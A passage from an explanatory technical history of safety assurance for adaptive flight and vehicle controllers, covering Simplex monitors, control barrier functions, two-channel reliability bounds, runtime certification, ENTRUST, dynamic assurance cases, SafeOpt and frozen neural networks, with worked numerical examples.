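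Sha also made an economic argument. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, uses the standard formula for the chance of completing a mission of length t without failure, e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Sha assumed that λ rises with a program's complexity and falls with the effort spent on it. Suppose that one complex program, built with the whole budget, has a 90.5% chance of completing the mission (λt = 0.1). If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, each version has a 74.1% chance, and a majority vote succeeds only 83.3% of the time even if the versions fail independently. But a backup one-tenth as complex, built with half the budget, has a 98% chance. The figures depend entirely on Sha's assumption about effort, but they show why spending a fixed budget on a small component may improve reliability more than dividing it among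 several large ones.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor leaves the complex controller alone until the last safe moment and then overrides it completely. In the 2010s, Aaron Ames and other control theorists developed control barrier functions into a practical method for intervening more gently. A filter based on these functions changes a command only when safety requires it, and then as little as possible.

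The designers define a quantity h that is positive or zero in safe states. For a car travelling at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d, with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2\times 8}$$

The filter then permits only those accelerations u for which

$$h' \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. This lets h shrink quickly while it is large and more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It follows that h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative and the car never hits the obstacle. Since d′ = −v and v′ = u, the condition works out as

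$$u \le -8 + \frac{8\alpha h}{v}$$

Suppose α is 1 per second, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and a learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². At that speed, an emergency stop takes 25 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | +8 m/s² | accelerates at 2 m/s², as commanded |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | holds its speed |
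| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | brakes fully |

If the controller had commanded braking at 5 m/s² at a distance of 35 metres, the filter would have left the command unchanged. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter can always find a permitted command. With many variables, a computer has to search many times a second for the permitted command closest to the controller's. This search is routine, but finding a suitable h is much harder because the designers must show that the actuators can always supply at least one permitted command.

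The proof uses a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 35 metres it can no longer avoid the obstacle, yet the filter still commands only half of full braking. The designers could instead use the weaker assumption of 5 m/s² in the formula. On a dry road, though, the filter would then brake at 3.75 m/s² from 45 metres away, where the original filter would have let the car hold its speed.

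### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Multiplying the failure rates of a complex component and a simpler second one overstates how much safer the second makes the system, just as it does for separately written versions of a program. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that engineers can instead multiply a failure rate by a different kind of probability.

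The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

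Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and a perfect B never fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. Then

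$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) \;=\; p_A \times p_B$$

The multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or does not, whichever demand comes along, so its imperfection says nothing about whether today's demand is a difficult one for A. News that B had just failed on this demand would be different, because it would suggest that the demand was difficult. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most

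$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$$

of demands, or one in 100,000.

The result requires that either channel can make the system safe by itself and that very little machinery connects the two. The claim about B must be that it never violates the critical safety properties. Working 99% of the time is not enough, and neither is satisfying a written specification, which may be wrong. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement on B slightly by allowing a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is tiny instead of zero. At worst, this adds that probability to the bound.

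The formula also treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. Suppose she thinks the developers were equally likely to have been very good or rather poor. If they were good, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, and if they were poor, p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.019. Her average estimates are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the earlier answer.

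Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, deals with this by collecting everything that could spoil both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, into one probability C. The bound becomes approximately

$$C + P_A \times P_B$$

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, the example gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ reduces this only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because shared errors then account for most of the risk. The same limit applies to an idea in ARP 4754A, a set of guidelines for developing aircraft systems, which lets a developer combine a Level C operating part with a Level A monitor to make a Level A component. Rushby thinks that the theorem may justify this. If the operating part fails at the Level C rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection in the monitor would give the required 10⁻⁹. But the chance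 of a shared error would also have to be well below 10⁻⁹, and no proof about the monitor can establish that.

Rushby argues that a 10⁻³ chance of imperfection is feasible for a formally verified monitor. Most of that allowance has to cover mistakes in translating the safety claim into logic. This leaves a doubt of only about 10⁻⁴ for the soundness of the proof tool, a target he does not consider very demanding. But HOL Light, a prover with a trusted core of only about 400 lines, turned out to have two soundness bugs.

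### The risk of acting when nothing is wrong

The product covers cases where the monitor fails to act when it should, but it does not cover false activation, where the monitor acts when it should not. Either of two shutdown systems can stop the reactor unnecessarily, so adding a second system makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. Unnecessary shutdowns in a power station mostly cost money, but false activation in an aircraft can kill people.

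Rushby applied this to a monitor that switches an aircraft into an adaptive mode. Let f be the fraction of flights that need the switch, c₁ the cost of failing to switch and c₂ the cost of switching wrongly. Then

$$\text{risk per flight} \;\le\; f c_1 (C + P_A P_B) + (1-f)\,c_2\,Q$$

where Q is the probability that the monitor has a fault capable of triggering it wrongly. Damage is rare, so 1 − f is almost 1, and nearly every flight is an opportunity for a false activation. Rushby concludes that Q must be "very small indeed".

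The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a monitor with such a fault triggers on every flight. His later version multiplies Q by the chance that a faulty monitor triggers. In the earlier illustration, adaptation prevented one accident in 20 million flights. If Q is 1% and every false activation causes an accident, adaptation would do more good than harm only if a faulty monitor triggered on fewer than one flight in 200,000. Rushby expects the most likely fault to be in the safety case, which would mean that the monitor works as specified but checks for the wrong condition.

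### The assumptions behind a self-checking pair

The self-checking pair described earlier is about the simplest monitor there is. A checker raises a flag if two controllers' outputs differ. In 2009 Rushby analysed a pair based very loosely on the A340's fuel computers, using a model checker to find the assumptions the pair depends on.

Rushby's model included two controllers that could fail by producing any wrong output. He claimed that the checker would flag every such failure, and used the tool to look for an exception. In 0.05 seconds it found one, in which both controllers failed together and gave the same wrong output. Rushby added the assumption that this does not happen, and the claim then passed.

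So far, he had defined both controllers as receiving identical sensor data. In a real aircraft some device has to distribute the data, so he added one that could fail and send anything to either controller. The tool found a case where the controllers received different inputs but their outputs still matched. After ruling that out too, he tested the most important claim, that if the checker raises no flag, the output is what a faultless controller would have given. This also failed, because the distributor could send the same wrong data to both controllers, which would then agree on a wrong answer.

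The 2009 paper lists three assumptions. Rushby's 2013 slides list four, because they separate two ways outputs can match when inputs differ.

| What must not happen | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Both controllers fail and give the same wrong output | It takes two faults, so it is improbable if they have no common cause, such as a shared power supply |
| Inputs differ, both controllers are healthy, and their outputs happen to match | A redesign removes it, by making the checker compare the inputs too |
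| Inputs differ, and a failed controller makes the outputs match | It takes two faults, so it is improbable |
| Both controllers receive the same wrong input | One fault is enough, so engineers should concentrate on the distributor |

Rushby doubts that engineers would have found the coincidence between healthy controllers by simulation. To run a simulation, they need a specific control law, and if they choose something like x + 1, different inputs never give the same output. His model left the law open, so the tool could use one that gives the same result for inputs of 4 and 5. He also proved that the assumptions are sufficient within the model.

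A pair of adaptive controllers would need something more, because their learned gains carry over from one moment to the next. If two healthy adaptive controllers receive slightly different sensor readings, their gains can drift apart, and the checker will eventually report a fault where there is none. Allowing a larger difference between the outputs would prevent the false alarm, but it would also hide small real faults.

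### A missed activation and a false one

"Monitors do fail", as one of Rushby's slides puts it, and his two examples failed in opposite directions.

Rushby classes the A340 fuel emergency of February 2005 as a missed activation, because the backup computers needed a signal that both main computers had failed, and that signal never came.

The logic monitored the computers' reports about themselves, and nothing independently checked whether the engines were getting fuel. Rushby argues that monitoring a component's own requirements is rarely much use, since the software may still satisfy them while the whole system is in a bad state. He would instead monitor the assumptions and claims in the safety case, such as the claim that the tanks feeding the engines contain enough fuel. Some assumptions are hard to observe, however. For example, no sensor can measure whether a fault that the designers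 thought impossible has occurred.

A monitor wrongly reset the displays on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, during an upset in May 1997. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as unbelievable, which was reasonable in normal flight but wrong in an upset, when losing instruments does the most harm. An engineer who estimated the risk from the rate of false alarms in ordinary service would therefore have badly underestimated it. The monitor's response mattered as much as its limit. Rushby considers a fuel monitor acceptable if it only warns the pilot, because a false warning does little harm, but he does not accept a monitor that resets the displays. If the A300's system had marked the roll rate as doubtful and left the displays on, the same mistaken assumption would have been fairly harmless.

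In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) argues that many fault-tolerant systems fail because their parts break in ways that the designers of the protection did not assume. Informal safety cases tend to state these assumptions vaguely and judge optimistically how likely they are to hold. Shared sensors are an obvious weak point. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus's flight controls have apparently had no critical failure in the parts where separate channels run differently written programs. The filter for angle-of-attack spikes in the A330 that pitched down off Australia in 2008 had no differently written alternative.

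### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the best operational evidence for a monitor that takes control, although the complex controller it overrides is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate on a target and fly into the ground. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014 and later added it to the F-35.

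The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the path comes too close to the ground. For an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up uses roughly 300 metres of height. Each second spent rolling upright before the pull-up uses another 140 metres. This is in effect a Simplex design, where the pull-up is the backup and the recoverable region is the set of positions from which the pull-up clears the terrain.

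Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. They worried about false activations because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and will switch off a system that makes unwanted pull-ups. Waiting until the last moment avoids most unwanted pull-ups, but it leaves little height to spare if the map or the aircraft's position estimate is wrong.

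By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. That is strong evidence, because an aircraft in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But the conditions were favourable, since the terrain was fixed, the aircraft were healthy, and engineers understand the pull-up very well. An aircraft that has lost part of its wing may not be able to pull 5 g, and a monitor designed for a 5 g pull-up would then act too late.

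Civil aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. It describes how to surround a function that is too complex for conventional assurance with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The 2021 edition extended this to aircraft systems generally. ASTM requires its committees to review each standard every five years, so this edition is due for review in 2026. F3269 gives developers a recognised architecture, which is part of what makers of adaptive controllers lacked when they had only DO-178B. But an authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft, and the developer still has to justify the boundary at which the monitor acts.

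### When the monitor takes over from the wrong controller

If the monitor is correct and the backup is adequate, logic doubt about the adaptive controller no longer matters for safety, and engineers who cannot prove that its gains converge no longer need to. The remaining logic doubt concerns two small components. This is a considerable improvement, and the drawback is modest on a healthy aircraft. The epistemic doubt is now about the monitor's sensors and its model of what the backup can do.

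Damage affects that model directly. In the roll example, suppose damage raises a from 1 to 2.5. The control surfaces can now stop the roll only if its rate is below 0.4. Suppose also that the adaptive controller has already learned a gain of 4 when a gust pushes the roll rate to 0.36. It commands full deflection, and the roll begins to slow:

$$x' = 2.5 \times 0.36 - 1 = -0.10$$

But 0.36 is past the monitor's threshold of 0.357, so the monitor hands control to the backup, whose gain of 2 suited the undamaged aircraft:

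$$x' = 2.5 \times 0.36 - 2 \times 0.36 = +0.18$$

Although the monitor and the backup have both worked as their designers proved they would, the roll rate grows. After about a fifth of a second it passes 0.4, beyond which no controller can recover the aircraft.

A backup with a gain of 3 would have saved the aircraft. But the designers would have had to foresee damage this severe to choose that gain, and if they had, a fixed controller would have been enough for safety. Simplex makes an unproven controller safe only where a proven one could also keep the aircraft safe. That is very useful when adaptation is meant to give a smoother ride or lower fuel consumption, but little help when it is meant to handle damage that no fixed controller can.

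Rushby's arrangement is the reverse. The conventional controller flies the aircraft until the monitor detects that one of its assumptions has failed, and then the adaptive controller takes over. The crew has adaptation when they need it but nothing proven left to fall back on, so the logic doubt about the adaptive controller matters again. Removing that doubt would require a learning controller with its own guarantees.

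## 2007 to 2026: proofs and assurance cases that are updated in operation

A proof completed before take-off has to cover every controller an adaptive system might become, although most of them will never exist. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) proposed doing some of the checking during operation, when software needs to check only the controller about to be used.

### Checking one configuration at a time

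His first example was simpler than adaptive flight control. Many aircraft run several functions on shared computers, and a configuration file allocates memory, processor time and connections to each function. In 2007 such a file could be 50,000 lines long. A mistake in it can disable several functions at once, and nobody can test every possible file, since even twenty settings with two options each allow over a million combinations. But a program can check the one file that technicians are about to load.

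Rushby extended the idea to systems that reorganise themselves in operation. Each component would publish a model of what it can currently do, and a faulty component would publish a weaker one. A sensor could report a range that should contain the true value, and widen it in difficult conditions. Suppose three airspeed sensors report 98 to 104, 101 to 107 and 130 to 132 metres per second, and at most one is faulty. The true value must then lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 101 and 104. The computer does not need a separate rule for rejecting implausible readings, like the one that caused healthy computers to disagree in the earlier three-sensor example.

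In the most ambitious version, software would search in flight for control actions that keep the aircraft safe whatever happens around it. A search at design time has to consider every state the aircraft might reach, while a search in flight can start from the present state and look only a short way ahead. Rushby thought this might make run-time analysis more credible than design-time analysis, but he acknowledged that the search required a great deal of computation and that the methods did not yet scale well enough.

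Only the calculations in a safety case can move into operation this way, because a machine cannot take over the human judgements. An authority would still have to accept the requirements, models and checking tool beforehand. The tool would then accept or reject each configuration, but its decisions would depend on the accuracy of its models. If its model of the aircraft omitted the actuator lag from the Rohrs counterexample, for instance, it could approve gains that make the real aircraft unstable.

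Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, adds practical detail to his idea of monitoring the assumptions and claims in a safety case. A false assumption is not always dangerous, so recording it may be enough. Safety claims sometimes need rewording so that a monitor can check them. For example, a monitor can never observe that fuel pumps will *eventually* move fuel, but it can check that they run at least once an hour.

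On the Boeing 777 that pitched up near Perth, the inertial unit's software assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty. No monitor could have checked this assumption directly. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. Engineers should not derive the expected behaviour from the program's code, because the code contains the mistaken assumption. The monitor may raise false alarms in situations that the testers never tried.

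A system that detects a problem must also choose a response, which does not always require a precise diagnosis. NASA's early Faultfinder system for jet engines had four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut down the engine or discharge the fire extinguisher. It had to diagnose the fault only well enough to choose among them.

These checks reduce epistemic doubt by replacing predictions about operating conditions with observations. But they add logic doubt about the software that interprets and responds to those observations. The blank displays on American Airlines Flight 903 show how harmful a wrong response can be. Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a trial on an aircraft.

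### A safety case for neural-network flight control

In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a University of York report for the US Air Force, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) tried to establish what an authority would have to accept about the learning itself in unmanned aircraft with controllers such as neural networks. Safety engineers usually base argument templates on successful safety cases, but no safety case for adaptive flight control existed, so the team worked from first principles. They thought it very unlikely that all of their outline arguments would survive.

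They divided an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. Adaptation is worth having mainly if it makes some of the unsafe behaviour safe. To argue that an adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one, a developer would have to show that:

1. it flies almost identically wherever the conventional controller is safe;
2. it is also safe in some situations where the conventional controller is not;
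3. its emergency behaviour cannot increase the risk in situations that were already safe.

Engineers can test the first point by giving both controllers the same inputs. They can test the second by simulating damage, but only the damage they think of. The third is the hardest to establish. The York team listed it as an assumption but noted that it should perhaps be a claim the developer has to support.

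They also outlined an argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a common British standard. For this argument, the developer must show that the benefit cannot be obtained without adaptation. This requirement is useful because a fixed controller with better-chosen gains would sometimes have been enough, as in the roll example with a damaged aircraft.

The report considers two ways of limiting what the network learns. One is to finish the learning during development, which makes the controller easier to assure but prepares it only for failures like those in its training data. A controller that learns in flight might cope better with real damage, but the York team called this a hypothesis and did not test it.

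The other approach is to let the network learn in flight but prove bounds on what it can do, so that engineers don't have to predict its exact behaviour. The York team took this idea from earlier work at the university on a special type of neural network. The difficulty is deciding what to limit. Suppose engineers never let the left and right ailerons differ by more than 10 degrees, which is ample for a healthy aircraft. An aircraft that has lost a wing tip might need 14 degrees just to stay level, so the limit would make it roll over. Alexander and colleagues therefore preferred limits on the motion of the whole aircraft, such as its roll rate. They did not know whether an aircraft could measure its motion well enough to apply such limits, and asked NASA for advice. A separate monitor that enforced the limits would also need extensive authority over the controls, which might complicate certification.

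Proven bounds reduce logic doubt, and a simple limiter can work with a network of any size. But someone still has to know which motions are safe for an aircraft with an unknown form of damage, so epistemic doubt about the damage remains.

### ENTRUST

Ten years later, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated ENTRUST, a software engineering method that combines run-time verification with an assurance case that updates itself. ENTRUST chooses among configurations of a system that already has its own low-level controls, rather than adjusting gains many times a second.

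The main example is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules. It can use any of the 7 combinations of one or more sensors at any of 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, which gives 147 configurations. When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the vehicle must find a suitable configuration within two seconds or stop.

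Before deployment, engineers use the model checker UPPAAL to verify a model of the controller. They check the rule about stopping and nine general properties, for instance that the controller never gets stuck and always carries out the plans it makes. They then write most of the assurance case, leaving gaps for results that depend on operating conditions.

In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slowed to one a second, and ENTRUST responded as follows:

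1. **Monitor.** The controller read the new rate and decided that the change was large enough to need analysis.
2. **Update the model.** It put the new rate into a Markov chain, a model that describes a system as a set of states with probabilities or rates for moving between them.
3. **Verify the candidates.** PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, calculated the expected number of accurate measurements and the energy use for all 147 configurations. The controller discarded those that broke either requirement, and chose the remaining one with the best balance of energy and speed.
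4. **Adopt the best.** The controller switched sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second.
5. **Regenerate the assurance case.** It filled the gaps in the argument with the new configuration and the verification results.

The old configuration had to be replaced because its two sensors together took only five measurements a second. At 2.8 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 3.6 seconds, so they would produce about 18 measurements over that distance, which is too few even if all were accurate. Sensors 1 and 2 together take nine a second, or about 28 per 10 metres at the new speed.

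The second case study was a prototype currency-trading system. Each of its six services, such as market data and order placement, had two interchangeable suppliers. The system had to complete at least 90% of its transactions successfully, with an expected response time of no more than five seconds.

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 147 | 64 |
| Verification time per configuration | under 10 milliseconds | under 30 milliseconds |
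| Time to verify them all | under 1.5 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Response if none is found in 2 seconds | stop | place no order |

The checks before deployment usually took several minutes per property, and always less than 12. In both studies the controller made the right choice after every simulated change. A vehicle that kept its original configuration would have taken only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres while its sensors were degraded. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 30 random trials for each of four vehicles, which had three to six sensors. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

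This is good evidence that the method works on small problems, but the vehicle was simulated and the researchers judged the assurance cases themselves. Verification time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and they considered their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. With six sensors, the vehicle would have 63 × 21 = 1,323 configurations. At 10 milliseconds each, checking them would take 13 seconds, so the vehicle would stop after two seconds. With five suppliers for each service, the trading system would have 15,625 configurations, and checking them would take nearly eight minutes. In related work on the vehicle, the researchers saved recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance, which often reduced the average time by a factor of more than ten.

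ENTRUST reduces epistemic doubt about whatever it measures, because the designers no longer have to assume that sensor 3 keeps its original rate. It doesn't reduce doubt about the parts of the model that stay fixed. In the example, the controller updated the sensors' rates but used the designers' figures for accuracy at each speed. If murky water made a fifth of the accurate readings inaccurate, a configuration predicted to take 20 accurate measurements would take only 16, and the new assurance case would still contain the claim that the configuration met the requirement.

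### When the verifier becomes critical

ENTRUST also adds logic doubt about the verification software, which is now part of the control system. If PRISM wrongly approves a configuration, the vehicle adopts it. Repeated use increases the risk. If 1,000 vehicles each reconfigure 100 times a year, and PRISM wrongly approves one configuration in a million, the fleet will adopt an unsafe configuration about once every ten years. With a static design, a verification tool has to verify only one configuration correctly, and engineers have months to notice an error.

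Rushby replied in 2007 that engineers already trust these tools to assess safety at design time, so they could trust them in operation too. This argument is partly convincing, since the mathematics is the same and the run-time problem may be smaller. But at design time, tests and reviews may catch a tool's error before anyone is at risk.

He also suggested that the software might produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Suppose a vehicle repeats a measurement until it succeeds. Each attempt takes 0.5 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time, so the expected total time T satisfies

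$$T = 0.5 + 0.2\,T$$

Even if a large program found the answer, 0.625 seconds, a very small checker can confirm it by substitution: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.625. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which they might be able to verify completely. The checker cannot test whether the 80% is correct, so certificates reduce logic doubt but not epistemic doubt.

Calinescu and colleagues relied instead on tests of the program that runs their controller models and on the long record of UPPAAL and PRISM in many fields. That record is useful but falls well short of the evidence aviation expects for critical software. The rule about stopping protects the vehicle when the verifier is too slow, but not when it gives a wrong answer, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A fixed monitor could limit the harm from a wrong answer if a proven backup can still recover the aircraft. Human operators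 could also approve major changes, as Calinescu and colleagues suggest, but only if the system can wait for them.

### Assurance cases that change in service

An assurance case can also change over months, as engineers learn how a system performs. Ewen Denney and colleagues introduced the term "dynamic assurance case" in 2015. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) defines it as a model of the safety argument that develops alongside the system, and in which confidence is reassessed after every change.

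Revisions have three main triggers. The system or its surroundings may change, so that part of the argument no longer applies. New tests or analyses may replace old evidence. A safety performance indicator, a measurement taken in service, may also cross a limit, casting doubt on a claim.

The safety case for the car in the first section assumes that the road allows a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². An indicator could track how often this is false during emergency stops. Suppose the manufacturer expects no more than one such case in 10,000 stops but records 12 in 20,000. At the expected rate there would be about two, and the chance of 12 or more would be about one in 700,000. The manufacturer should therefore stop relying on the assumption and perhaps lower the car's top speed until engineers have revised the argument.

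This reduces epistemic doubt, but only after cars have driven on the bad roads. It works best when warning signs are frequent. Counting catastrophes would be useless for an airliner, because a fleet might fly for decades without one. Engineers therefore have to choose earlier signs and argue that these precede accidents. They also have to set the limits, and a badly chosen limit can leave a problem undetected or stop a safe system.

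Who accepts the revised case depends on how fast the case changes. For safe.trAIn, a rail control system that uses machine learning, Marc Zeller and colleagues let development software add new test evidence to the case automatically. An independent authority then assesses each version, concentrating on the latest changes. If a system adapts within seconds, an authority has no time to assess each version, so a program would have to decide whether to accept it based on some measure of confidence.

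Diemert explains that a confidence number is a poor basis for such decisions because people can easily mistake a confidence of 0.96 for a 4% failure rate, and because there is no standard way to tell whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 matters. Diemert also cites a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that no experiment had shown the published methods for calculating confidence to be trustworthy, and that many of the methods gave unexpected results on counterexamples.

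Diemert's own method, Certus, describes belief with phrases such as "very high belief" instead of numbers, which avoids false precision. Engineers write the rules for combining these phrases, and a rule can automatically lower the belief in a claim when an indicator passes a limit. But a mistaken rule will give the wrong answer every time it applies. Diemert evaluated Certus through several analyses and one case study, so its value for decisions in operation is still largely unproven.

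### Learning within a safe set

The methods above check a system after it has changed. Some learning methods instead guarantee that each learning step is safe. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, which tries new settings only when a statistical bound shows that they are safe.

Let f(k) be the safety margin an aircraft would have with gain k, so that k is safe if f(k) ≥ 0. Nobody knows f, but engineers can measure it by flying with a particular gain. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that turns a few measurements into an estimate μ(k) for every gain, together with an uncertainty σ(k) that grows with distance from the measured gains. The guarantee depends on a confidence bound:

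$$|f(k)-\mu(k)| \;\le\; \beta\,\sigma(k)$$

If measurements are exact, β can equal B, an upper limit on the complexity of f. More precisely, B limits a mathematical norm that is larger for functions that take large values or change sharply. If measurements are noisy, one standard result gives

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma+1+\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where R describes the size of the noise, γ measures how much the measurements could reveal about f, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound is ever wrong.

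The safe set contains every gain for which the lowest value allowed by the bound, μ(k) − βσ(k), is at least zero. To see how it expands, take exact measurements and B = 2, and suppose that the designers know a gain of 3 is safe because they have measured f(3) = 1. With a common choice of Gaussian process, the estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\mu(k)=e^{-(k-3)^2/2}, \qquad \sigma(k)=\sqrt{1-e^{-(k-3)^2}}$$

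The safe set then runs from 2.53 to 3.47, so the system may test a gain of 3.4. If it measures a margin of 1.2 there, the safe set grows to cover about 2.48 to 4.2. SafeOpt keeps testing safe gains that might perform best or extend the safe set. It may never find a better gain that lies beyond an unsafe range, because it will not cross that range.

The safety guarantee depends on B. If the correct limit were 4, the first measurement would guarantee safety only up to 3.25. The margin at 3.4 could be as low as −0.6, so a system that assumed B = 2 would have tested a gain that might be unsafe. Measurements can rule out values of B that are too small. In the example, any function that fits both measurements has a norm of at least 1.23, so B cannot be 1.2. But no finite number of measurements can show that B is large enough, since f might have a narrow dip between tested gains.

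SafeOpt therefore reduces epistemic doubt about the tested gains and their neighbours, and the doubt that remains is mostly about B and the choice of Gaussian process. This would be an improvement if engineers could justify B from physics, but they usually cannot. In 2024 Christian Fiedler and colleagues called the need for a limit such as B a central obstacle to practical use. They also found that programs based on SafeOpt typically replaced the proper β with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. This is logic doubt, because the theorem is correct but does not apply to the software. Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version that needs only a limit on how steeply f can change, which engineers may find easier to estimate.

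In 2016 Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause successfully used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor drone, starting from settings that were safe but performed poorly. The original algorithm suits controllers with only a few settings to tune, because it checks a grid of possible values. With 100 values for each setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion.

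A damaged aircraft is a much harder case for SafeOpt than a working machine that only needs improving. The aircraft may have no gain known to be safe, and it may not have time for a series of tests. Damage also changes f, so measurements from before the damage can make a dangerous gain look safe.

### Learning controllers on real vehicles

Another approach lets a controller learn quickly by restricting which part of it can change. In 2022 Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech flew a drone with a controller called Neural-Fly in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second. They had trained a neural network beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data, and its weights stayed fixed in the air. The network supplied a set of typical wind effects, and the controller learned only how to combine them:

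$$\text{wind force} \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

Here x is the drone's state, φ is the fixed network, and a is a short list of coefficients that the controller keeps updating. Because the estimate is linear in a, a stability proof similar to the one for the one-parameter controller applies. The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that depends on sensor noise, how quickly the wind changes, and how well the fixed network can represent the wind.

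In 2025, Elena-Sorina Lupu and colleagues published an extension of this approach to ground vehicles. Their network also used camera images of the terrain, and the controller again adjusted only the last layer while driving. They proved that the controller was stable and tested it outdoors on a tracked vehicle and a car-like robot, including on slippery slopes and with degraded actuators. It performed significantly better than an adaptive controller without the terrain images.

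These results are encouraging because they combine a proof with tests on real machines. Restricting learning to the last layer keeps logic doubt low even when the rest of the network is large. The epistemic doubt is whether the fixed part of the network can represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. A network trained on wind may not be able to represent a broken rotor, and the proof would then guarantee only that the error stays within a bound too large to be useful. Like the earlier flight trials, these tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

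Verifying a whole neural controller is still much harder, even after its learning has stopped. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues verified the stability of a fixed neural controller for a simulated drone that moved only in a vertical plane, a system described by six variables. If the controller could change its weights in flight, a direct proof would have to treat each weight as another variable. Adding 23 adjustable weights, the number in NASA's F-15 network, would raise the total from six variables to 29, and the proof could take far longer. In 2026 Diemert still described the assurance of self-adaptive systems as an open research problem.

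## 2018 to 2026: rules that stop learning before deployment

While researchers worked on proofs for controllers that learn in operation, authorities had to decide how to regulate neural networks that manufacturers already wanted to sell. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. Its developers had frozen it after training, so every clinic used the same program.

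Aviation authorities have also drafted their rules for networks that stop learning before deployment. Freezing a network has the advantages of any static design, but it only stops the behaviour from changing. Engineers still have to show that what the network learned is safe.

### Why a frozen network raises both doubts

A neural network calculates an output f(x, w) from an input x, such as a camera image, and a long list of numbers w, its weights. The developers collect n examples, each with its correct answer y, and a program searches for the weights that give the smallest average error:

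$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i,w),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Once the search ends, the developers fix the weights.

Suppose the network has to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. An engineer can write "report the runway whenever it is visible within 3 kilometres", but cannot define a runway in pixels. The training examples supply that part of the requirement, so an unrepresentative set amounts to a wrong requirement.

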